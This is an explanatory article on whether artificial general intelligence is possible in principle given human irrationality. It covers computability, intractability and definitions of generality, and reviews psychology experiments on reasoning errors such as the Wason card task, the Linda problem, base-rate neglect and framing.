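# Whether artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, given that human reasoning is far from rational

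## What the argument claims, and what "possible in principle" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can. The debate over whether such a machine could exist dates back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped found computer science, collected objections to thinking machines. One group of objections starts from the finding that people in experiments break elementary rules of logic and probability, often in predictable ways. Yet people also learn languages, run hospitals and prove theorems, and they are still the standard example of general intelligence.

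Writers draw opposite conclusions from human irrationality. Some argue that no machine could capture human intelligence, because it must be something other than orderly reasoning, or that beings who reason so badly could never build a mind. Others argue that general intelligence evidently does not require good reasoning, so a machine would have to meet a lower standard.

AGI is possible in principle if logic, physics and the unavoidable limits on computation do not rule it out, even if engineers cannot build it today. This claim is much weaker than a forecast that AGI will be built, since a machine can be possible in principle and never exist because nobody pays for it or works out how to make it.

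### Three arguments against AGI

Critics usually put the case from human irrationality loosely. Written out in steps, it separates into three arguments.

Argument A concerns ideal rationality, meaning reasoning that never breaks the rules of logic, probability and expected utility. (The expected utility of a choice is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and added up. The rule is to take the choice with the highest total.)

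- A1. General intelligence requires ideal rationality.
- A2. No machine can have ideal rationality.
- A3. Therefore no machine can have general intelligence.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. A2 is probably true, since the limits on computation apply to perfect reasoning too. A1 is doubtful, because people seem to have general intelligence without being ideally rational.

Argument B concerns rules.

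- B1. Human thought does not consist in following rules.
- B2. Computers only follow rules.
- B3. Nothing that only follows rules can do everything human thought can do.
- B4. Therefore no computer can have general intelligence.

People who argue this way often leave out B3, but the conclusion does not follow without it. An aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) distinguishes whether cognition is computable, meaning that some program could match human behaviour, from whether human cognition is computed, meaning that the brain itself works by running something like a program. Cognition could be computable even if brains do not compute.

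The computer scientist Peter Denning recently made an argument of this kind. TechNews' *圖靈假設一開始就錯了？* (2026) reports that in his book *Turing's Mistake* he denies that AI can ever master tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but can't put into words. Rapaport gives the everyday example of turning left at junctions, which he does without thinking and had to watch himself do before he could teach his son the steps.

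Argument C concerns the builders.

- C1. People are poor reasoners.
- C2. No builder can make a reasoner better than itself.
- C3. A machine with general intelligence would have to reason better than people do.
- C4. Therefore people cannot build a machine with general intelligence.

C3 is easy to overlook. AGI only has to match people, so a machine with all its builders' faults would still qualify. C3 therefore needs other support, most likely from A1, the claim that general intelligence requires ideal rationality.

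Optimists argue that because people are generally intelligent but not ideally rational, general intelligence does not require ideal rationality. The argument is valid, and its conclusion contradicts A1. It does not establish what general intelligence does require, which might be harder to build than a perfect logician.

### The computing terms

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that someone or something can follow without insight. Rapaport's definition also requires that the algorithm finish with its goal accomplished, and that whoever carries it out can always do the current step and know which comes next. Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides both 48 and 18 is an example. The steps are to divide the larger number by the smaller, repeat this with the smaller number and the remainder, and stop when the remainder is 0. The remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the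 answer is 6, the last remainder before 0.

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a device that carries out algorithms. It has an endless tape divided into squares and a head that reads one square at a time, writes or erases a symbol, and moves left or right, following a fixed table of rules. For example, a machine can add one to a number written as a row of 1s by moving along the row to the first blank, printing a 1 and stopping. A *universal* Turing machine can read the rules of any other Turing machine from its own tape and follow them, much as a laptop can run any program installed on it.

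The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person can work out by following exact steps. A clerk can do long division from written instructions, for example, so some Turing machine can do it too. The main evidence is that mathematicians defined "exact steps" in quite different ways, and their definitions cover the same functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis*, writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis. It does not imply that everything a brain does is a step-by-step method, so it cannot settle argument B on its own.

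A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections with adjustable weights. Each unit computes its output from a weighted sum of its inputs. For example, a network for sorting photographs takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a score for "cat", and training adjusts the weights until the scores are accurate. A logic circuit is a network of gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that turns input bits into output bits. A calculator chip, for example, contains a logic circuit that adds two binary digits.

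A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle, but only with resources that grow too fast with the size of the problem for any real computer. Rapaport's example is perfect chess, which a computer could play by writing out every possible game, but this would take more space and time than the universe has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* sets out the usual dividing line, which is whether the number of steps grows like a polynomial, such as n² for an input of size n, or faster, such as 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, a computer would take a hundred-thousandth of a second for n² steps and about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ.

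### Five meanings of "impossible"

Someone who calls AGI impossible may mean any of five things.

- Uncomputable: no algorithm does the job, however long it runs. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. This is the halting problem.
- Physically impossible: the laws of nature forbid the machine. A computer that completed each step in less than the shortest measurable interval of time would probably fall under this heading.
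- Intractable: an algorithm exists, but no real computer could finish it. Perfect chess belongs here.
- Unlearnable from available data: a suitable program could exist and run quickly, but no learning method could find it from the examples anyone could collect. A good cipher is like this, since a short program does the encrypting and yet samples of its output do not give away the key.
- Beyond human builders: the machine could exist, and a cleverer species might make it, but people never will, just as chimpanzees will never make a radio.

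Uncomputability, physical impossibility and intractability would each make AGI impossible in principle. Unlearnability would do so only if the shortage of data were unavoidable, for instance because the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the difficulty of the task. If more data would solve the problem, it is an engineering problem. Argument C concerns the limits of human builders, so even if it is sound, AGI could still be possible in principle.

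To show that AGI is uncomputable, a critic would need a mathematical proof like Turing's. Rapaport reviews the attempts and finds none that has won general acceptance, with a possible exception for conscious experience. He concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI should fail. This does not show that AI can succeed, and he sets physical limits aside.

Other critics object to particular systems. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts objections to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, by the kind of limit they invoke.

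| Type of limit | What the sceptic claims about human-level language | Arguments that Guerzhoy places here |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can produce it | Roger Penrose, from Gödel's theorem; Ada Lovelace, 1843 |
| Intractable | Producing it would take too many steps | Jerry Fodor, on working out which facts a change leaves untouched |
| Unlearnable | Language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | Yann LeCun, on models of the world; Judea Pearl, on reasoning about interventions |
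| Too little capacity | No setting of a language model's weights would produce it | The "stochastic parrots" comparison with simple word-sequence statistics |
| Category error | Producing it is not a computational process at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, on learning meaning from text alone |

Guerzhoy also distinguishes claims that something is uncomputable or intractable, which need proof, from claims that it may be, which are only conjectures.

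His main finding is that a surprising number of the arguments are ultimately about learnability, including several that sound stronger. LeCun, for instance, objects that language models lack a model of the world. Mathematical results show that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the open question is whether training on text would produce a world model. Experiments can refute claims of this kind. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that neither GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, nor any other system that learned from text alone could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, did so the same year.

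The finding partly reflects how Guerzhoy sorts the arguments. When a critic denies that language models contain some mechanism, Guerzhoy reads the denial as a claim about learnability unless there is reason not to. He also gives no tally. And a lack of capacity in language models would count against only one machine design. He does identify a recurring kind of argument in this debate, which seems to describe a temporary weakness of current systems but would, if correct, establish a fundamental limit that nobody has demonstrated.

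Some of Guerzhoy's placements are debatable. Lovelace wrote of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Guerzhoy places this under uncomputability, but "we know how" is at least as much about the people giving the orders. That would make Lovelace an early source for C2, the premise that no builder can make a reasoner better than itself.

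### What "general" means

Definitions of AGI vary widely. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI set the test at $100 billion in profit. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) classifies definitions by whether the machine must be able to do the tasks straight away or be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks are anything at all, anything important, or anything people can do. The definition used here covers tasks that people can do and allows the machine to learn them.

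Breadth is also separate from level of ability. In September 2026, after OpenAI suggested that its new Astra model might be AGI, Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. These examples suggest that a machine can be general without reasoning at the highest possible level, which A1 makes a condition of breadth.

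LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast in December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists, and they are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system "in the Turing Machine sense" can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains are approximate Turing machines. He thought it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess. Goldfeder and colleagues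 credit Elon Musk with the full argument, but according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, his post consisted of the words "Demis is right".

LeCun answered that the disagreement was mostly about words. He granted that the brain is Turing complete in theory (able to carry out any algorithm, given unlimited time and memory) but objected that it runs most algorithms very inefficiently. However, the paper he co-wrote with Goldfeder and colleagues calls the brain's Turing completeness "far from an obvious fact" and argues that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite.

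Arithmetic supports the claim that people can compute only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. A question with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ possible input patterns, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules that answer yes or no to every pattern. With only ten inputs, that is already about 10³⁰⁸ rules. But almost all of them are patternless tables that nobody would want to compute, and as n grows, every physical machine runs out of room for them, just as brains do. So the count shows that people cannot compute every rule, but it gives no reason to think a machine could not match people.

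Hassabis's standard is too loose if a system can meet it just by being Turing complete. A laptop with no software is Turing complete, apart from its finite memory, but nobody would call it intelligent. Hassabis also speaks of learning, which is more demanding, and then the amount of time and data the learning takes matters. He and LeCun disagree less about that than their language suggests.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that generality is always relative to a set of tasks. In his definition an agent A is general only with respect to a family of tasks, a distribution μ that fixes how often each task τ comes up, a performance measure Π, and a budget B of computing, memory, data and time. The agent's generality score is its average performance:

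G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)]

Suppose a program scores 0.9 on arithmetic and 0.2 on conversation, and the pass mark is 0.7. On a test that is nine-tenths arithmetic, it averages 0.83 and passes. On an even mixture, it averages 0.55 and fails. Majumdar's proof that generality is never absolute is almost as simple. It takes one task the agent does well and one it does badly, and puts all the weight on one or the other. Since nobody would test for generality with a single task, the theorem is less of a problem for ordinary talk of AGI than it sounds. But it does mean that anyone who uses the word "general" must say which tasks they mean and what resources they allow.

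Majumdar also explains why some popular definitions of AGI fail. "Can solve any problem" includes the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. "Can learn anything" conflicts with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible task. He also objects to "human-level", because people differ so much and there is no agreed list of human tasks. That is a fair complaint against the definition used here, which is imprecise about borderline cases, but this does not affect arguments meant to rule out anything close to human ability.

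In all three arguments, "general" must have this human-relative sense, and the machine must have resources that some physical device could have. If "general" in argument A meant "universal", its conclusion would be true but would not rule out a machine as general as a person, because people are not universal either.

### Arguments that prove too much

An argument proves too much if it would also rule out something that plainly exists. For arguments that artificial general intelligence is impossible, the obvious test case is human intelligence. The test is to replace "machine" with "person", or "build" with "evolve", and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, either a premise is false or it relies on a difference between people and machines that the argument's defender has to name.

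P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly, such as a completed sudoku. Arguments from intractability usually assume that P and NP differ, which Guerzhoy notes computer scientists widely believe but have not proved. He supposes that a sceptic shows, on that assumption, that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable. Since the Earth has produced such creatures by physical means, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP differ than accept that something so unlikely happened.

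More likely, the sceptic's proof was about a different problem from the one evolution solved. Intractability describes how the work grows across an infinite set of ever larger problems, usually in the worst case, whereas evolution had to produce one species once. Guerzhoy finds this kind of mismatch in a published proof that machine learning cannot reach human-level AI.

The test also counts against Rapaport's chess comparison. He suggests that human-level cognition might be computable but out of practical reach, since it is probably at least as complex as chess. But perfect chess would need more space and time than the universe has, while human-level cognition fits inside a skull. A better comparison is with good chess, which computers already play.

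How much the test can show depends on the kind of impossibility claimed. The existence of people proves that general intelligence is physically possible, and that it needs no more space than a human body and no more time than a human life. It does not refute the claim that general intelligence is uncomputable, because someone like Penrose can reply that brains do something no Turing machine can. It also does not prove that a language model could learn from text what a child learns with a body, a family and an inherited nervous system. For argument C, the comparison has to be with evolution, which produced human reasoners without any reasoning.

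## How far human reasoning departs from logic and probability

Argument C begins with the premise that people are poor reasoners, while the optimists need only the weaker claim that people are not ideally rational. Both sides draw on experiments that psychologists have run since the 1960s. The main results are easy to reproduce, but psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether they show that people are irrational and, if so, how irrational.

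### The rules of ideal rationality

Ideal rationality involves four kinds of rule.

- Valid inference: accept what follows from your premises and nothing that doesn't. "If it rains, the match is off" and "the match is on" together imply that it isn't raining. If the match is off, nothing follows about the rain, since the referee may be ill.
- The probability axioms: no probability is below 0, a certainty has probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.
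- Bayes' rule: on learning some evidence E, change the probability of a hypothesis H to P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E). The starting probability P(H) always counts, however striking the evidence.
- Consistent preference: if you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C, and don't change your choice when someone describes the same options in other words.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of the fourth kind will choose as if maximising expected utility.

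The probability axioms imply the conjunction rule, that two things together are never more probable than either one alone. For example, the probability of rain tomorrow is the probability of rain with wind plus the probability of rain without wind. The second number can't be negative, so rain with wind can't be more probable than rain.

Breaking the rule can cost money. Suppose a woman thinks rain with wind is more likely than rain. She values a ticket that pays $1 for rain with wind at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 for rain at 40 cents. A bookmaker sells her the first and buys the second from her at those prices, so she is 20 cents down. If it rains with wind, the two payments cancel out, and if it stays dry, neither ticket pays, so in both cases she loses the 20 cents. If it rains without wind, she owes the bookmaker another dollar and loses $1.20.

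The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that, outside random sampling, probability theory restricts how one person's estimates fit together but does not determine how likely an event is. Someone can therefore satisfy every rule of probability and still be badly wrong about the world.

### Wason's four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test of everyday logic in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

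The correct choice is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Neither the K nor the 2 can break it, because the rule allows a consonant to be paired with any number. In 1970, Wason and his colleague Philip Johnson-Laird pooled the early results from 128 people. Only 4% chose A and 7, while 46% chose A and 2 and 33% chose A alone.

*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined the results of 228 later experiments, counting only people who made one of the four standard choices (A alone, A and 2, A and 7, or all three of these cards). Of those people, 19% chose the correct pair when the rule was abstract, and 29% did when it concerned an everyday topic, such as destinations and means of transport. These percentages overstate how well participants did, because they leave out everyone who chose any other combination.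 In one experiment with 351 people, 20 chose the correct pair, which is 9% of those who made a standard choice but 6% of all participants.

Success rose to 64% when the rule was about what people may do, for example that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most participants then checked the beer drinker and the person who was too young, as logic requires. The task was slightly different, since they took the rule for granted and looked for people breaking it. But the result shows that most people can search for a counterexample when the topic prompts them to.

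Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, defend even the usual wrong answer to the selection task. They treat each card as a possible experiment and ask how much turning it over would be expected to reduce someone's uncertainty about the rule. In their example, someone testing whether eating tripe makes people sick has good reason to ask tripe eaters how they feel and sick people what they ate. Asking a healthy person will probably reveal nothing, because there are so many healthy people and so few of them have eaten tripe.

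In their model, either the rule holds or the two properties are unrelated. Uncertainty is measured in bits and starts at one bit if these two hypotheses are equally likely. The middle column below applies their formula when the first property (the vowel, or eating tripe) occurs in 10% of cases, and the second (the even number, or feeling sick) occurs in 10% of the cases that lack the first. The right-hand column uses figures closer to the actual cards, with vowels on 20% of them and even numbers behind half of the consonants.

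| Card | Expected gain, both properties rare | Expected gain, vowels and even numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A (first property present) | 0.76 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 2 (second property present) | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 7 (second property absent) | 0.05 bits | 0.11 bits |
| K (first property absent) | 0 | 0 |

When both properties are rare, A and 2 are the best two cards to turn, and they are the cards people most often choose. With realistic figures for letters and numbers, turning the 7 is more useful than turning the 2. The defence therefore works only if people apply in the laboratory a habit that suits a world in which most interesting properties are rare. That is plausible, though Oaksford and Chater say that a good fit with the data does not by itself show that the behaviour is rational. But experimenters usually ask whether the rule holds for the four cards on the table. Turning the 2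 cannot reveal a violation, so the habit gives the wrong answer here, even though it may be sensible in general.

The meta-analysis offers some support for the less flattering view. Ragni and colleagues found only two theories precise enough to predict how often people make each choice. According to the one that fitted better, people err because they fail to consider every card or to see why counterexamples matter. Johnson-Laird had helped devise that theory in 1970, so he was not a neutral judge. Ragni and colleagues also left Oaksford and Chater's model out of the comparison because its predictions were less precise, so they did not refute it.

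### Linda and the conjunction rule

Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 students at the University of British Columbia a description of Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. By the conjunction rule, the second cannot be more probable than the first, but 85% of the students chose it.

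Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how well each description matches Linda and give that as the description's probability. In a longer version of the task with eight descriptions, the average rankings by probability and by resemblance correlated at 0.98.

The students broke no rule if they understood "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this explanation in several ways. They asked 119 other students to rate the probability of each statement on a scale, which gives no reason to read one as excluding the other, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When they reworded the first statement to make clear that Linda might or might not also be an active feminist, 57% still made the error. They also asked 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% chose the feminist bank teller, which is the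 worse bet.

Doctors also make this error when judging symptoms, so it is not limited to students or personality sketches. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising doctors to rank, by likelihood, the possible symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung. The doctors tended to rank partial paralysis together with breathlessness, a typical symptom, above partial paralysis alone. Across five such problems, they made this error 91% of the time on average. When asked how they had understood the question, 60 of 62 doctors said they took each symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

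The result that is hardest to explain by the wording of the question comes from a bet on a die with four green faces and two red. The experimenters would roll it 20 times, and participants picked a sequence and won $25 if it came up. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. Whenever the longer sequence comes up, the shorter one does too, so the longer one can never be the better bet. But it has a larger share of green, which makes it look more typical of the die, and 65% of the students who played for real money chose it. The question never mentioned probability, so they can't have misunderstood the word.

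Small changes to the question can make the error much rarer. In another problem, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher than the first for 65% of students. The error rate fell to 25% when students estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% when they also had to estimate first how many of the men were over 55.

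### A positive test for a rare disease

Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a disease. A test detects every case but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone about whom nothing else is known tests positive. Bayes' rule gives the probability that they have the disease:

P(disease given positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 people, the one who is sick tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 who are healthy. So one of the about 51 people who test positive has the disease, or about 2%.

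In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues put almost exactly this question to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% gave the right answer and 45% answered 95%. The most common answer was therefore nearly fifty times the correct one. Someone gets it by subtracting the 5% error rate from 100% and ignoring how rare the disease is.

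The original question did not say that the test catches every case, and a reader could take "a false positive rate of 5%" to mean that 5% of positive results are false, which would make 95% correct. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) instead used the standard medical terms, with a sensitivity of 100% (no missed cases) and a specificity of 95% (5% of healthy people test positive). The median answer from 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants was again 95%. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) got the same median from 414 family doctors in Istanbul, though they suspect that the technical terms confused some of the doctors.

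Respondents in both surveys also estimated the chance of disease after a negative result. The correct answer is zero, because the test detects everyone who has the disease. The median answer in both surveys was 5%.

A larger trial tested whether doctors consider how common a disease is when they interpret a positive test result. In *Does prevalence matter to physicians in estimating post-test probability of disease?*, Agoritsas, Courvoisier and colleagues (2011) described a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity to 1,361 physicians and asked how likely it was that a patient who tested positive had the disease. They told different groups that the disease affected 1%, 2%, 10%, 25% or 95% of people, and gave one group no figure. The correct answer rises from 50% for the group told 1% to over 99.9% for the group told 95%. In every group, between 67% and 82% of the physicians chose the range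 95% to 99.9%, which is correct only for the group told 25%. After allowing for lucky guesses, the researchers estimated that 9% knew how to work out the answer.

As with the heart attacks, people do better when given counts. According to Johnson and Tubau, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage raised the success rate across a range of such problems from 16% to nearly 50% by replacing percentages with numbers of people. Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, reworded the Casscells question this way, and 72% of their participants solved it. Cosmides and Tooby thought evolution had equipped people to reason about how often things happen, not about the probability of a single event.

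Other researchers attribute the improvement to the structure of the reworded problem. Its counts make it easy to see the sick people as part of everyone who tests positive, and remove most of the arithmetic, because the solver only has to compare 1 with 51. Johnson and Tubau note that counts without this structure are not much better than percentages, which suggests that the structure matters more than a supposed evolved preference for counts.

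These results show that many people can reason correctly about base rates when the problem is laid out for them, but not that the original answers were reasonable. The two versions contain the same information, so an ideally rational person would give the same answer to both.

Morgan and colleagues also asked practitioners about realistic patients, and the errors there came mainly from the starting estimates. One patient was an elderly man with smelly urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. The median estimate of his chance of having a urinary infection was 20%, but the evidence supported at most 1%. A positive urine culture should multiply the odds of infection by 9, and the median adjustment was 9. But because the initial estimates were so high, the median estimate after a positive result was 80%, when the correct figure was at most 8.3%. The error was large enough to affect treatment,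 as 71% of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics after a positive result.

### Preferences that depend on wording

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the standard experiment on consistent preference. Students imagined an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

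Both versions offer the same two programmes. Either choice is defensible, but someone with consistent preferences would make the same choice in both versions. The two groups of students should therefore have chosen alike, but their choices differed widely. Each student saw only one version, so the inconsistency is between the groups, not within any one student's answers.

In 2014 Many Labs, a project to repeat well-known psychology experiments, tested framing on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, though it was smaller than in the original study. Some participants may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it a better outcome than 400 certain deaths, and misreadings like this could account for part of the effect. In *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, Kahneman explains framing by how easily particular thoughts come to mind,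 so that describing an outcome as lives saved draws attention to different features of it than describing it as deaths.

### Whether the errors are real

The philosopher L. J. Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show people to be irrational in their underlying ability to reason. Roughly, he held that a rule of reasoning can be justified only by showing that it fits the considered intuitions of ordinary people. Because those intuitions are also the evidence for what people's reasoning ability consists in, he concluded that this ability cannot conflict with the correct rules. On his view, when an experimenter marks an answer wrong, either something has interfered with the person's reasoning, such as haste or lack of schooling, or the experimenter is applying the wrong rule.

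Cohen thought that experimenters often applied the wrong rule. For example, he denied that the frequency of a disease in the whole population must govern a judgement about one patient. This objection is fair for real patients, who usually see a doctor for a reason, but weaker for the Casscells question, where respondents had to assume that they knew nothing about the person's symptoms. The conjunction rule is even harder to dispute as a norm. Tversky and Kahneman point out that it holds in several rival theories of probability, including Cohen's own.

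The participants' own reactions are mixed evidence for Cohen's view that people have the right rule and sometimes fail to apply it. As he would expect, most students did not try to defend their answers about Linda once the experimenters discussed them. One accepted the rule and said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A group of doctors also seemed surprised and dismayed by their mistakes. But when Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students a correct argument about Linda alongside one based on resemblance, 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing, so some reflection did not bring those students' intuitions into line with the rule.

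Even if Cohen is right about underlying ability, his argument does not show that people are ideally rational in the sense that argument A requires, because a person who breaks a rule through haste has still broken it.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared people's answers with their scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test. People with higher scores were more likely to choose A and 7, the textbook answer, in Wason's task. This supports the textbook answer, since it would be odd for the most able students to favour it if it were only a logician's prejudice. It doesn't prove that the answer is right, because the SAT may reward familiarity with the same kind of textbook.

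People with higher SAT scores were almost as prone to some other errors as people with lower scores. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and West found almost no link between SAT scores and framing effects when each person saw only one version of the problem. The same was true of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it.

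Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar pattern with statistical training. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller, compared with 82% of untrained students using the same rating scale. But when each participant saw only one of the two statements, doctoral students in decision science ranked them much as undergraduates did. Ability and training seem to help people apply a rule once they notice that it is relevant, but help less when nothing in the question reminds them of it, as with most decisions outside a laboratory.

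### How much irrationality remains

*Ending the Rationality Wars* argues that the dispute between psychologists who study biases and their evolutionary critics is mostly rhetorical, and that the two sides' central claims are largely compatible. That seems right for the experiments described here. The critics have shown that many people reason well when a problem comes in a suitable form, and the psychologists who study biases have shown that the same people often go wrong when it doesn't.

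These results show that people are not ideally rational, since a single clear violation would be enough. The dice game is probably the best example, because real money was at stake and one option could not be better than another. Anyone defending ideal rationality would have to explain away that result, the card choices and the medical estimates.

It is much harder to say how often people reason badly. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they warned that their results could not be used as an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. Error rates also vary with how a question is presented, from 65% down to 11% for the heart attack question, so averaging them would not give a general rate of human irrationality. It would also be wrong to dismiss the errors as laboratory curiosities, because many practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics to a man who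 almost certainly had no infection.

C1, the premise that people are poor reasoners, is true if "poor" means falling short of the ideal. The experiments do not support the stronger claim that people cannot reason well even under good conditions, because most of them tested individuals who answered unfamiliar questions once and without help. People who build machines can take months over a problem, write down their calculations and have colleagues check them. Experiments with the Linda problem cannot show how well people reason under those conditions.

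## Whether general intelligence requires rational reasoning

Argument A depends on premise A1, that general intelligence requires ideal rationality. Optimists reply that A1 is false because people are generally intelligent but not ideally rational. People are generally intelligent almost by definition, since AGI means a machine about as general as they are. The card choices, dice bets and medical estimates show that people are not ideally rational.

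In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks apply similar reasoning to large language models. As Erika Johnson reports for their university, UC San Diego, they point out that people have false memories and biases and that nobody masters every subject, so such failings should not disqualify a machine either. They conclude that current language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do. The comparison with human error cannot establish that by itself, because many things make mistakes without being intelligent. Their positive evidence is what the models can do, from holding a conversation to solving doctoral-level problems in several fields.

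The optimists' argument has the same limit. It shows that a being can be generally intelligent without being ideally rational, but human intelligence might depend on something that no machine can have. People's reasoning errors don't settle whether it does, because that depends on how brains work.

### Why no physical reasoner is ideally rational

An ideally rational person would never hold beliefs that contradict each other. Suppose Carla believes that Anna or Ben took the key, that Anna didn't take it, and that Ben didn't take it. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but all three could not, so it isn't enough to compare beliefs in pairs. One method that always works is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic claims. Carla's beliefs involve two basic claims, one about Anna and one about Ben, so her table has four lines, and none makes all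 three beliefs true. Each extra claim doubles the number of lines, so n claims need 2ⁿ lines.

In a 1986 book, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. He calculated that even in 20 billion years it could not finish the table for 138 logically independent beliefs, which would have about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells the example with 140 beliefs, but incorrectly describes the items to check as pairs of beliefs rather than lines of the table. 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.

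Better methods than a truth table exist. Engineers routinely use programs that can check formulas with millions of variables by exploiting the structure of formulas from chip design and similar work. But nobody has found a method that is quick in every case, and none exists if P and NP differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a proof that they differ would let computer scientists say without qualification that such problems are intractable in general.

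Probabilities cause the same trouble, because a complete table of probabilities for n yes-or-no claims has 2ⁿ entries. A doctor who considered 30 symptoms and diseases would need over a billion numbers, and one who considered 300 would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A belief network needs fewer because it records only how each claim depends on the few that directly influence it. If each of the 30 claims depends on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough.

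The doctor still has to calculate with those numbers. In 1990, the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities from a belief network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. His proof turns the question of whether beliefs are consistent into one about probability. In Carla's case, imagine tossing one fair coin to decide whether Anna took the key and another to decide whether Ben did. "Anna or Ben took it" and "Anna didn't" are both true with probability 1/4. Adding "Ben didn't" lowers the probability to 0. Beliefs are consistent exactly when this probability is above 0, so a quick way to calculate exact probabilities would also be a quick way to check consistency. Three years later, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard if the accuracy has to be guaranteed.

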